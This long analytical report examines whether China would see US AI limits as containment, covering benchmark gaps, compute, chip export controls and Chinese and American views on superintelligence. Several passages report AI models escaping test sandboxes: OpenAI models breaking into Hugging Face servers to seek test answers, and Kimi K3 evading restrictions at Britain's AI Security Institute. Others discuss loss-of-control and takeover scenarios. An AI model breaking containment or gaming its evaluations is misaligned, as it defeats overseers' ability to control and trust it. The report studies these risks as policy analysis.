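# Would China see AI restrictions as an attempt to hold it back, and what would that mean for an international agreement?

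## What counts as an AI restriction, and where the United States and China stand

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. As those systems have improved, scientists, officials and some of the companies that build them have proposed limits: a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, a temporary stop to training (a pause), or a slower rate of improvement. Most of these proposals need both countries to take part, because if only one stops, the other will still create the danger that the limit was meant to prevent.

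Chinese officials and commentators have often described American limits as attempts to keep China behind. This suspicion can arise even when both sides act in good faith. If both countries agreed to train nothing more capable than the best model each has today, the country in front would keep its better models and larger stock of chips, while the country behind would lose the chance to catch up. The leading country might propose this rule because it feared a catastrophe, or only because it feared being overtaken. The other country can't tell which from the text, so it has to judge from other evidence, such as what the leading country would give up under the rule and what else it is doing at the time.

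In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, meaning to slow it without stopping it. Hajdari (2026), discussing the petition in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, pointed to the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models and doubted that a country in China's position would agree to slow down. That inference depends on whether the gap is shrinking or growing, because a general slowdown hurts a country that is catching up but may help one that is falling behind.

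### Four kinds of restriction

The word "restriction" covers four arrangements, which differ in whom they bind and who chose them.

One state can impose controls on another. In January 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department began deciding case by case whether Nvidia may sell its H200 AI chip to Chinese buyers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips.

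A state can also limit its own firms, as China did in July 2023 with its Interim Measures for generative AI (AI that produces text and images).

Companies can limit themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds set in advance.

Finally, states can agree on limits with each other, though no treaty yet caps the training of AI models. The nearest example with wide membership is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China signed along with the United States and more than two dozen other countries. It records shared concern about AI risk but does not require signatories to stop any activity.

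Chip controls are the first kind of restriction, and a treaty against dangerous AI would be the fourth, so China's anger at chip controls is weak evidence that it would refuse a treaty. It is still some evidence, because a government subject to another state's controls will consider that state's treaty offer with those controls in mind.

### The terms of the debate

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most mental work. *Superintelligence*, or "smarter-than-human AI", means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The distinction matters for a treaty because a government may want AGI for its economy and still fear superintelligence.

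A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far less capable than the best models.

*Compute* is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Regulators are interested in compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few firms can make them. A single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centers.

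Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model* because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published this way. China's leading developers publish many open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private. A ban on releasing dangerous parameters would therefore formally apply to both countries but interfere much more with how Chinese companies do business.

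*Containment* is a policy of holding back a rival state's growth in power. Americans coined the term for their policy toward the Soviet Union, and Chinese officials use the word 遏制 (*ezhi*) for what they believe the United States is doing to China. The accusation is about purpose, so a limit that slows China's AI is not containment if the people who imposed it would have wanted it no matter which country was behind in AI.

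### How far apart the models are

The two countries are close on Arena, the measure that newspapers quote most. Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 was rated above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000. By March 2026 the gap was 39 points, and Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described it as "effectively closed". Eight months later it was 39 points again, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons, compared with about 85 for the 2023 lead.

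The AI Index also gives the March lead as 2.7%. This widely quoted percentage means little because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Arena has a more serious weakness, which IT之家 points out. Its votes record which answer people like, and people may not notice which model is better at difficult work.

Harder tests show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on in advance. The best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old index. On the new one, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese model did worst on scientific work and expert-level questions, though it beat every American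 model on one test of computer tasks. Much of the increase in the gap came from the change of tests, but the gap then grew on the new index too. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a somewhat alarmed commentary on a Chinese business site, reported that by early December the best American model had risen to 65 and the best Chinese model only to 47.

| Measure | Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Source |
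|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | Fortune |
| Arena rating | February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | Stanford HAI |
| Arena rating | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | Stanford HAI |
| Arena rating | November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 | IT之家 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | October 2026 | 58 | 46 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | December 2026 | 65 | 47 | 18 | Huxiu |

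Other analysts measure the gap in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in that estimate, but it is close to Epoch AI's average. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave a much shorter lag of two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That article, published on 9 October, opened with a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis published its harder index less than three weeks later.

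Most likely, Chinese models come close to American ones in everyday use but lag by several months on the hardest work, and that lag grew during the autumn of 2026. A Chinese official could still find credible support for saying either that China has nearly caught up or that it is falling behind.

### Chips and money

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave a lower figure for China, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate covers only ownership and leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

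Smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's compute, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. That is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, compared with a world total that Stanford HAI put at 17.1 million. China's own factories are far from making up the shortfall. Huawei, its main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

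These ratios would affect how China sees a limit. A treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve a seven-to-one American advantage, but the United States would be the first to reach a ceiling set at the same level for both countries.

American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion raised by Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI, whose figures cover venture capital and similar funding. The figures omit investment by the Chinese state through "guidance funds", which are government-backed and seek a return while also serving official priorities. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China announced a further state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. American public funding is smaller, with federal AI contracts and grants totaling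 about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

Including the omitted money would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if the whole $184 billion had been spent in the last ten of those years, it would average about $18 billion a year. With that added to China's private total, American private investment would still be about nine times larger. The private figures also exclude what established companies spend on data centers from their own revenue.

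### Who speaks for China

"China said" can refer to anything from a speech by President Xi Jinping to a column in a tabloid, and these sources deserve very different weight.

Xi's speeches and the decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee carry the most authority, because all lower-ranking officials must work within them. When Xi meets a foreign leader, each government publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. Officials choose the wording carefully, so a phrase in the American readout but not the Chinese one is worth noticing.

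Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, and regulations from its ministries and agencies rank next. They show what the government is prepared to enforce. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the lead on AI passed from the science ministry to the Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet, and how the state's economic planners gained influence after ChatGPT appeared. It also finds that Chinese leaders repeatedly loosen control over technology companies when they believe the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, how tightly they control AI companies depends a good deal on which of the gap figures above they believe.

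China's foreign ministry states the country's official position on other governments' actions, and its commerce ministry does the same for trade controls. Their statements are good evidence of that position but weaker evidence of the thinking behind it, because neither ministry leads on AI policy and a spokesperson asked about a new American measure has little reason to do anything but object.

Articles in the same party publication can differ in authority. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, prints Xi's speeches next to articles by officials and scholars, which carry only their authors' authority. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, carries more weight than a signed column by an outside contributor. State outlets that write for foreigners, such as *China Daily* and the more combative *Global Times*, seldom announce policy, but they show what message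 officials are content to send abroad. They sometimes acknowledge China's shortcomings. The October article in *China Daily* also quoted Chinese experts on the country's weaknesses in advanced chips, difficult reasoning and original research.

Chinese academics cannot commit their government to anything, but they explain the reasoning that ministries reduce to slogans. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that American controls had expanded from single firms to the whole process by which China produces frontier AI. Cai also conceded that Chinese models still trail and that foreign pressure will not necessarily make them stronger.

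Some scholars also help shape regulation. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar ones. Singer and Sheehan report that the final rules, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Companies are the least reliable guide to state policy, and their commercial interests influence what they say about regulation, but in this case the regulator made concessions on the point that Baidu cared about.

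## What each country's officials, scientists and companies say about smarter-than-human AI

A treaty against superintelligence makes sense only to a government that believes someone could build it and that it might escape control. If Chinese leaders thought the danger was imaginary, they would look for another motive behind an American proposal to limit superintelligence, and the obvious one is a wish to hold China back. What people in each country say about the danger therefore affects how China would interpret a proposed limit.

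### Chinese officials

Chinese regulators first described a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, in a safety framework of September 2024. The drafters could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. A year later, a second version added that the AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, also cites a commentary on the regulator's website in which an expert explained that the second version's principle of "preventing loss of control" concerned threats to human survival. The third version came out in September 2026. Xinhua's *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026), the state news agency's account of that week's cybersecurity events, reports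 only that it updated the list of risks and the measures against them.

The frameworks are voluntary for companies, but officials are now writing firmer rules for agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to the user. Officials have also commissioned a mandatory national standard on agent safety. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026), a signed column in *People's Daily*, counts that standard among the country's safeguards. These rules cover how agents behave once people use them, and the May guidelines, as Reuters describes them, don't stop companies from training more capable models.

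On 16 November 2026, the party journal *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and accelerating rise in capability that might begin once AI systems can improve AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article warns that an AI might come to pursue aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive the result. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. The *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down.

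It is hard to know whether the article signals a change of policy. jacquesthibs concedes that some may read it as the journal's own view. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, while the usual term for the runaway process is 智能爆炸. On the same day, *Qiushi* published an essay with a very different premise. In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵*, the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026) argued that AI is a machine that people built and supply with data, not a new species.

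One test is whether later articles took up the warning. Two weeks afterward, in the *People's Daily* article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang (2026) included loss of control in a list of risks that began with false answers and the misuse of data. Zhang wanted close monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems, with lighter rules for the rest, and did not mention an intelligence explosion. Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and can't speak for the Central Committee, but the article resembles what officials were writing before November.

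Their usual formula comes from a July 2026 speech in which Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the journal's website, explained that AI development would stagnate if it were steady but slow, and would be reckless if it were fast but unsteady. A writer who accepts this can take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still see no case for a pause.

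Zhong (2026) did so on the same website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong was responding to an accident at OpenAI in July. Researchers were testing how well two of the company's models could find and exploit security flaws, and had blocked their direct access to the internet. The models broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

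In the article, Zhong concluded that a growing number of people see loss of control as a "real" risk, but opposed refusing to develop or use AI. Zhong blamed American policy, saying it leaves too much to the market. That doesn't explain what happened in August, when a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported on 13 September that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had written an essay on governing AI, which he presented as part of the five-year plan's modernization of national security. He named six principal risks, including one to the security of China's political regime, which Rao (2026) highlighted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber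 could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), noted that deepfakes and influence operations came first in the essay and cyberthreats second, and that it did not mention human extinction.

The omission is weak evidence of what other leaders think, because Chen heads a ministry that exists to catch spies and protect the party's rule, so a list that begins with subversion is to be expected. The essay is better evidence that at least one powerful official sees frontier AI partly as a weapon that Americans could use against China. Someone with that fear might welcome limits on American models without believing in superintelligence, and would object to any limit that restricted Chinese models but left American ones in place.

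### American officials and the argument for winning

President Trump spoke against limits several times in September 2026. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". He wanted to preserve America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and ruled out working with China on the technology while America was ahead. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying of people who want to slow AI down, "What they wanna do is stop our progress." Trump took an argument about safety for an attempt to hold his country back, which is close to the suspicion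 that Chinese commentators voice about American limits.

By 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump was saying that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He also said "It may be too super", which jacquesthibs quotes as a remark about superintelligence. On 29 September, however, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, so an American official who says "super intelligence" may mean any AI. On the day of the order, the White House also announced a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies.

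In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America has to build superintelligence first. He wrote that someone would build it soon whatever America did, and that the first country to have it would gain a military advantage no rival could overcome, which an authoritarian government could use to dominate the world. He also argued that America needs a comfortable lead, because a country with a rival close behind couldn't risk stopping to repair a dangerous system. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

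The case for racing depends largely on whether the winner could control what it had built. If it could not, coming first would only determine whose system escaped. A comfortable lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so America could pause alone for roughly that long before losing its lead, but Trump has said he will not slow down at all. The case for racing also assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. If it isn't, America is taking the risks of a race without a serious competitor.

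Even if the argument is right, American leaders who promise to stay ahead give Chinese officials one more reason to distrust their proposals for limits.

### Scientists

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have joined Western colleagues in warning about loss of control. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), published in *Science*. So did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy who chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. With Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, they warned that companies might build systems that people could not bring back under control, possibly leading to human extinction. They wanted governments to be able to halt the development of a model with worrying capabilities.

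In March 2024, Yao, Xue and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zeng Yi signed a statement in Beijing with Hinton, Bengio and other foreign scientists. It proposed several red lines, including a ban on any AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help.

Zeng has given the strongest public warning, telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction, both soon and in the long run. In the same speech he called existing AI a set of information-processing tools without real understanding, so he evidently thinks a system can be dangerous without having a mind. In January 2026 *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), in which a commentator at the newspaper remarked on how enthusiastically people discuss AGI, then asked Zeng why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

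Chinese scientists were familiar with the idea of smarter-than-human AI well before the current boom. In 2015, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building it and expected it to be clear by 2025 whether it could be done. He also listed recursive self-improvement (AI designing better AI with little human work) among the advantages of machines.

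Several of these scientists helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. This network of universities and state-linked institutes presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), found that CnAISDA's main work at the start was to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests models itself. "Safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name, but the Chinese name reverses the order.

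Other Chinese scholars think the danger is exaggerated or misconceived. Zhou's essay gives the fullest argument. He writes that AI consists of data and computation, all of which people supply. It can organize everything known about relativity, but only after someone like Einstein has created the theory. Because AI doesn't question accepted opinion, he argues, in Galileo's time it would have said that the sun goes around the earth. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a symposium in *Qiushi*'s sister journal Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool of production and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the policy scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts that AI is of much economic use outside the technology industry.

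Even if Zhou is right about creativity and consciousness, people could still lose control of AI. Zhong made this point on *Qiushi*'s own website by retelling the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, uses up the earth to make them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need Einstein's originality to do it. That break-in is also hard to reconcile with Jiang's complaint that AI can handle only explicit and repetitive tasks.

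Tang Shiqi, who leads Peking University's school of international studies, discusses AI in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a collection of essays in the provincial party journal Qunzhong. Tang thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds but still lacks intuition and moral feeling, and leaves open whether it will always lack them. Because AI learns from human beings, Tang expects its relations with people to be complicated and dangerous for as long as people deceive and fight each other.

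American scientists are divided too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behavior onto machines. Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Zhong quoted LeCun and Hinton for the two positions but cited no Chinese scientist for either, though Zhong could have cited any of Yao, Zeng and Zhou.

### Companies

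Employees of American companies made the most alarming statements of 2026. In early September three Anthropic researchers warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. They did not consider today's systems an imminent threat of that kind, but said the technology was advancing much faster than expected. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). In an essay published the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described modern AI as something people grow rather than design, and admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems.

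Chinese executives talk freely about very capable AI, mostly with less alarm. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A model that trains itself might cross the red line that Yao, Xue and Zeng endorsed in Beijing, depending on how much people would still approve and supervise.

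From remarks like these, jacquesthibs concludes that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's statement is a clear exception, but the general impression may still be right, and it would explain the difference in tone. An executive who imagines AI about as capable as an employee will mostly think about products and jobs, while one who imagines it far surpassing any person has to ask who would control it.

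Executives in both countries also have a commercial motive for what they say about AI. Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits when customers expect AI to keep growing. Critics accuse American laboratories of using warnings about AI to advertise how powerful their products are. The commercial motive is weaker for individual researchers, who gain little by calling their employer's work a threat to humanity.

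### Surveys

Opinion surveys are fairly good for comparing Chinese and American views on AI in general, but poor for comparing views on superintelligence. Ipsos (2024) asked people in 32 countries about AI products for its *AI Monitor*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked Americans about "superhuman" AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

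| Survey | Respondents | Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2024 | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 39% agree | 83% agree |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built? | 64% say one or the other | no Chinese sample |
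| Grace and colleagues, 2018 | 352 machine-learning researchers | How many years until an even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers? | 76 years | 28 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | 2,778 AI researchers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | 5% (median for all countries) | 5% (median for all countries) |

The 44-point gap in the Ipsos survey is too large to be an accident of sampling, although its online respondents in China were more urban and better educated than the general population. But the survey question was about products and services. A person can expect AI to improve hospitals and still want nobody to build a machine that outperforms all of humanity, and many of the Americans who wanted superhuman AI delayed may also use a chatbot every day. We can't tell from these results whether the Chinese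 public would support a ban.

In the older survey of researchers, respondents with a first degree from a Chinese university expected machines to surpass workers almost half a century sooner than those with an American one did. This suggests that belief in very powerful AI is not limited to Americans. However, Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had studied, and some of the Chinese group probably worked in the United States. They also collected these answers in 2016, years before ChatGPT. All four surveys predate the warnings of September 2026.

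### Censorship and translation

China has less public debate about extinction from AI than America does, and censorship makes the difference hard to interpret. Chinese media are still allowed to cover the subject. *Global Times* reported the Anthropic researchers' warning within two days of the American press. Guangming Online, a state-run news site, reprinted the report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) retold Pachocki's essay at length and rather excitedly, under a headline announcing the birth of "alien minds" that might escape control.

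Chinese coverage of AI risk can leave out China's own part in it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with colleagues in April 2025, Chinese spies steal an American model and the two governments race toward superintelligence. Within a day, a Chinese technology outlet summarized it under a headline about superintelligence taking over the world, and the article soon appeared on two large news sites. The summary left out China entirely, so its readers got a story about a catastrophe that Americans might cause. A censor might have objected to the parts about China, or the editors may have removed them to be safe.

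One altered summary can't show how common the practice is, but it illustrates why the absence of Chinese calls for a pause is weak evidence that Chinese authors don't want one. They may be unable to publish an argument that the party's AI policy is dangerous and that China should stop first. American employees can sign petitions, resign in public and give interviews. A worried engineer in Beijing has fewer ways to say so, and foreigners would find it hard to tell that engineer from a contented one.

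Articles in *Qiushi* have to satisfy party editors, so its 16 November warning that AI could threaten human survival shows that the leadership tolerates the idea and perhaps wants officials to hear it. The warning is better evidence of the leadership's views than one scholar's private opinion, but it isn't a policy decision.

Few foreign readers know Chinese, so what they see also depends on what a small number of translators choose to translate. The *Qiushi* warning and Zhou's much calmer essay appeared on the same day, and someone who read only one of them in English would get a one-sided view of how worried the party is. The translation of a single term can also mislead. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to 通用人工智能. Many translators translated this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI",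 which covers ordinary chatbots.

### Does China care only about applications?

Many analysts draw a simple contrast between an America that pursues or fears superintelligence and a China that wants useful AI in factories and hospitals. Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University, argues for this view from the Chinese side in *China's AI Strategy*. He describes a pragmatic path of specialized systems with tangible returns and regards the American pursuit of AGI as speculative. His account is supported by the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

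Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, thinks the contrast rests on a misunderstanding of how the Chinese system works. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. In Johnson's view, support for applications and AGI is part of the same program. Johnson goes too far in treating Wu's words as a sign of what the party-state believes, since Wu is a chief executive and does not speak for the Politburo.

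State research funding is better evidence of what China's government wants. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring other routes to AGI alongside large language models, including AI that learns by acting in an environment. A government interested only in applications would have little reason to pay for this research. China's government might still want AGI without wanting superintelligence.

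The preference for applications may also come partly from a shortage of chips. Yang, who calls AI a tool, admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips and has been better at following than at inventing. Yang presents the shortage as a chance to find a more economical path than the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. With a tenth of the world's AI compute, China would have reason to say this whatever it actually wanted, and its stated preference might change if the shortage ended.

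Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese leaders as loosening control when they feel behind and tightening it when they feel strong, which suggests that attitudes to risk also change with circumstances. Regulators were strict with technology companies from about 2020 to 2022, when Chinese leaders were confident. They softened their draft rules on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored some of that confidence. However, the pattern is based on very few changes, and a troubled economy also contributed to at least one of them, the softening of the AI rules.

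Events in 2026 only partly fit the pattern. The guidelines on agents came in May, when the published rankings showed China close behind. In July, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Leaders who felt strong might do that. But *Qiushi* published its warning in November, after Chinese models had fallen further behind on the harder tests. Singer and Sheehan's account would predict less talk of danger at that point. An article doesn't slow AI development, though, so it is a poor test of their theory. The requirements regulators put into the mandatory standard for agents would be a better test, particularly if the gap is still growing when they finish it.

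If China's leaders have no interest in superintelligence, they would give up little by agreeing to ban it. But if they have only put off pursuing it because they lack chips, a ban would make permanent a disadvantage that they blame largely on American export controls.

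## American export controls on chips and models, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also restricted two AI models.

### Chips, from October 2022 to January 2025

In his first term, Trump restricted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List so that American firms needed a license to sell to it. The October 2022 rule covered whole classes of goods: the most advanced AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and technical support for making them. It also applied to some goods made abroad, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. Washington imposed the rule for military reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay hostile to the controls, describes two main arguments for them. China's army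 could use the chips in supercomputers that model weapons, and a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion could give the army whatever civilian companies develop.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to stay under the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed its performance thresholds so that the H800 needed a license too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and to more chipmaking tools and software. It also put companies across China's semiconductor industry on the Entity List. The US government justified both extensions on the same military grounds.

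The Biden administration published its last and broadest control, the AI diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule limited exports of AI chips to most countries and, for the first time, exports of the parameters of advanced models. The administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting controlled chips through third countries, and officials again cited possible military use. China Daily's editorial *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) complained that the rule pushed AI in the opposite direction from what the two governments had agreed at talks in Geneva eight months earlier.

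The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, but it was still restricting China's access to chips. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, an even weaker chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. It reversed that ban within months.

### The H200, sold on conditions

The January 2026 rule allowed H200 sales case by case, under certain conditions. Nvidia must pay the US government a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. By mid-May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. Trump had defended the sales as good for American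 jobs and taxpayers, but sales of the newest chips were still barred.

If every buyer took its full allowance, the approvals would cover about 750,000 chips. An H200 has roughly the raw processing power of an H100, so these chips would provide slightly more computing power than the total smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. By 25 May Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said that the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own. The Fudan analysis instead attributes this to the American terms, arguing that a backdoor might be added to chips while they are in American custody, and that accepting the tests and the revenue share would mean accepting Washington's authority over China's supply chain.

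Both explanations may be right, since Beijing also has a chip industry to protect. Either way, China hesitated to accept a large amount of computing power that it badly needed. This suggests that its government would not accept terms just because they helped it catch up, and that it might also resist a treaty in which American officials would inspect Chinese hardware.

### The June 2026 directive

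On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company would need a license to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

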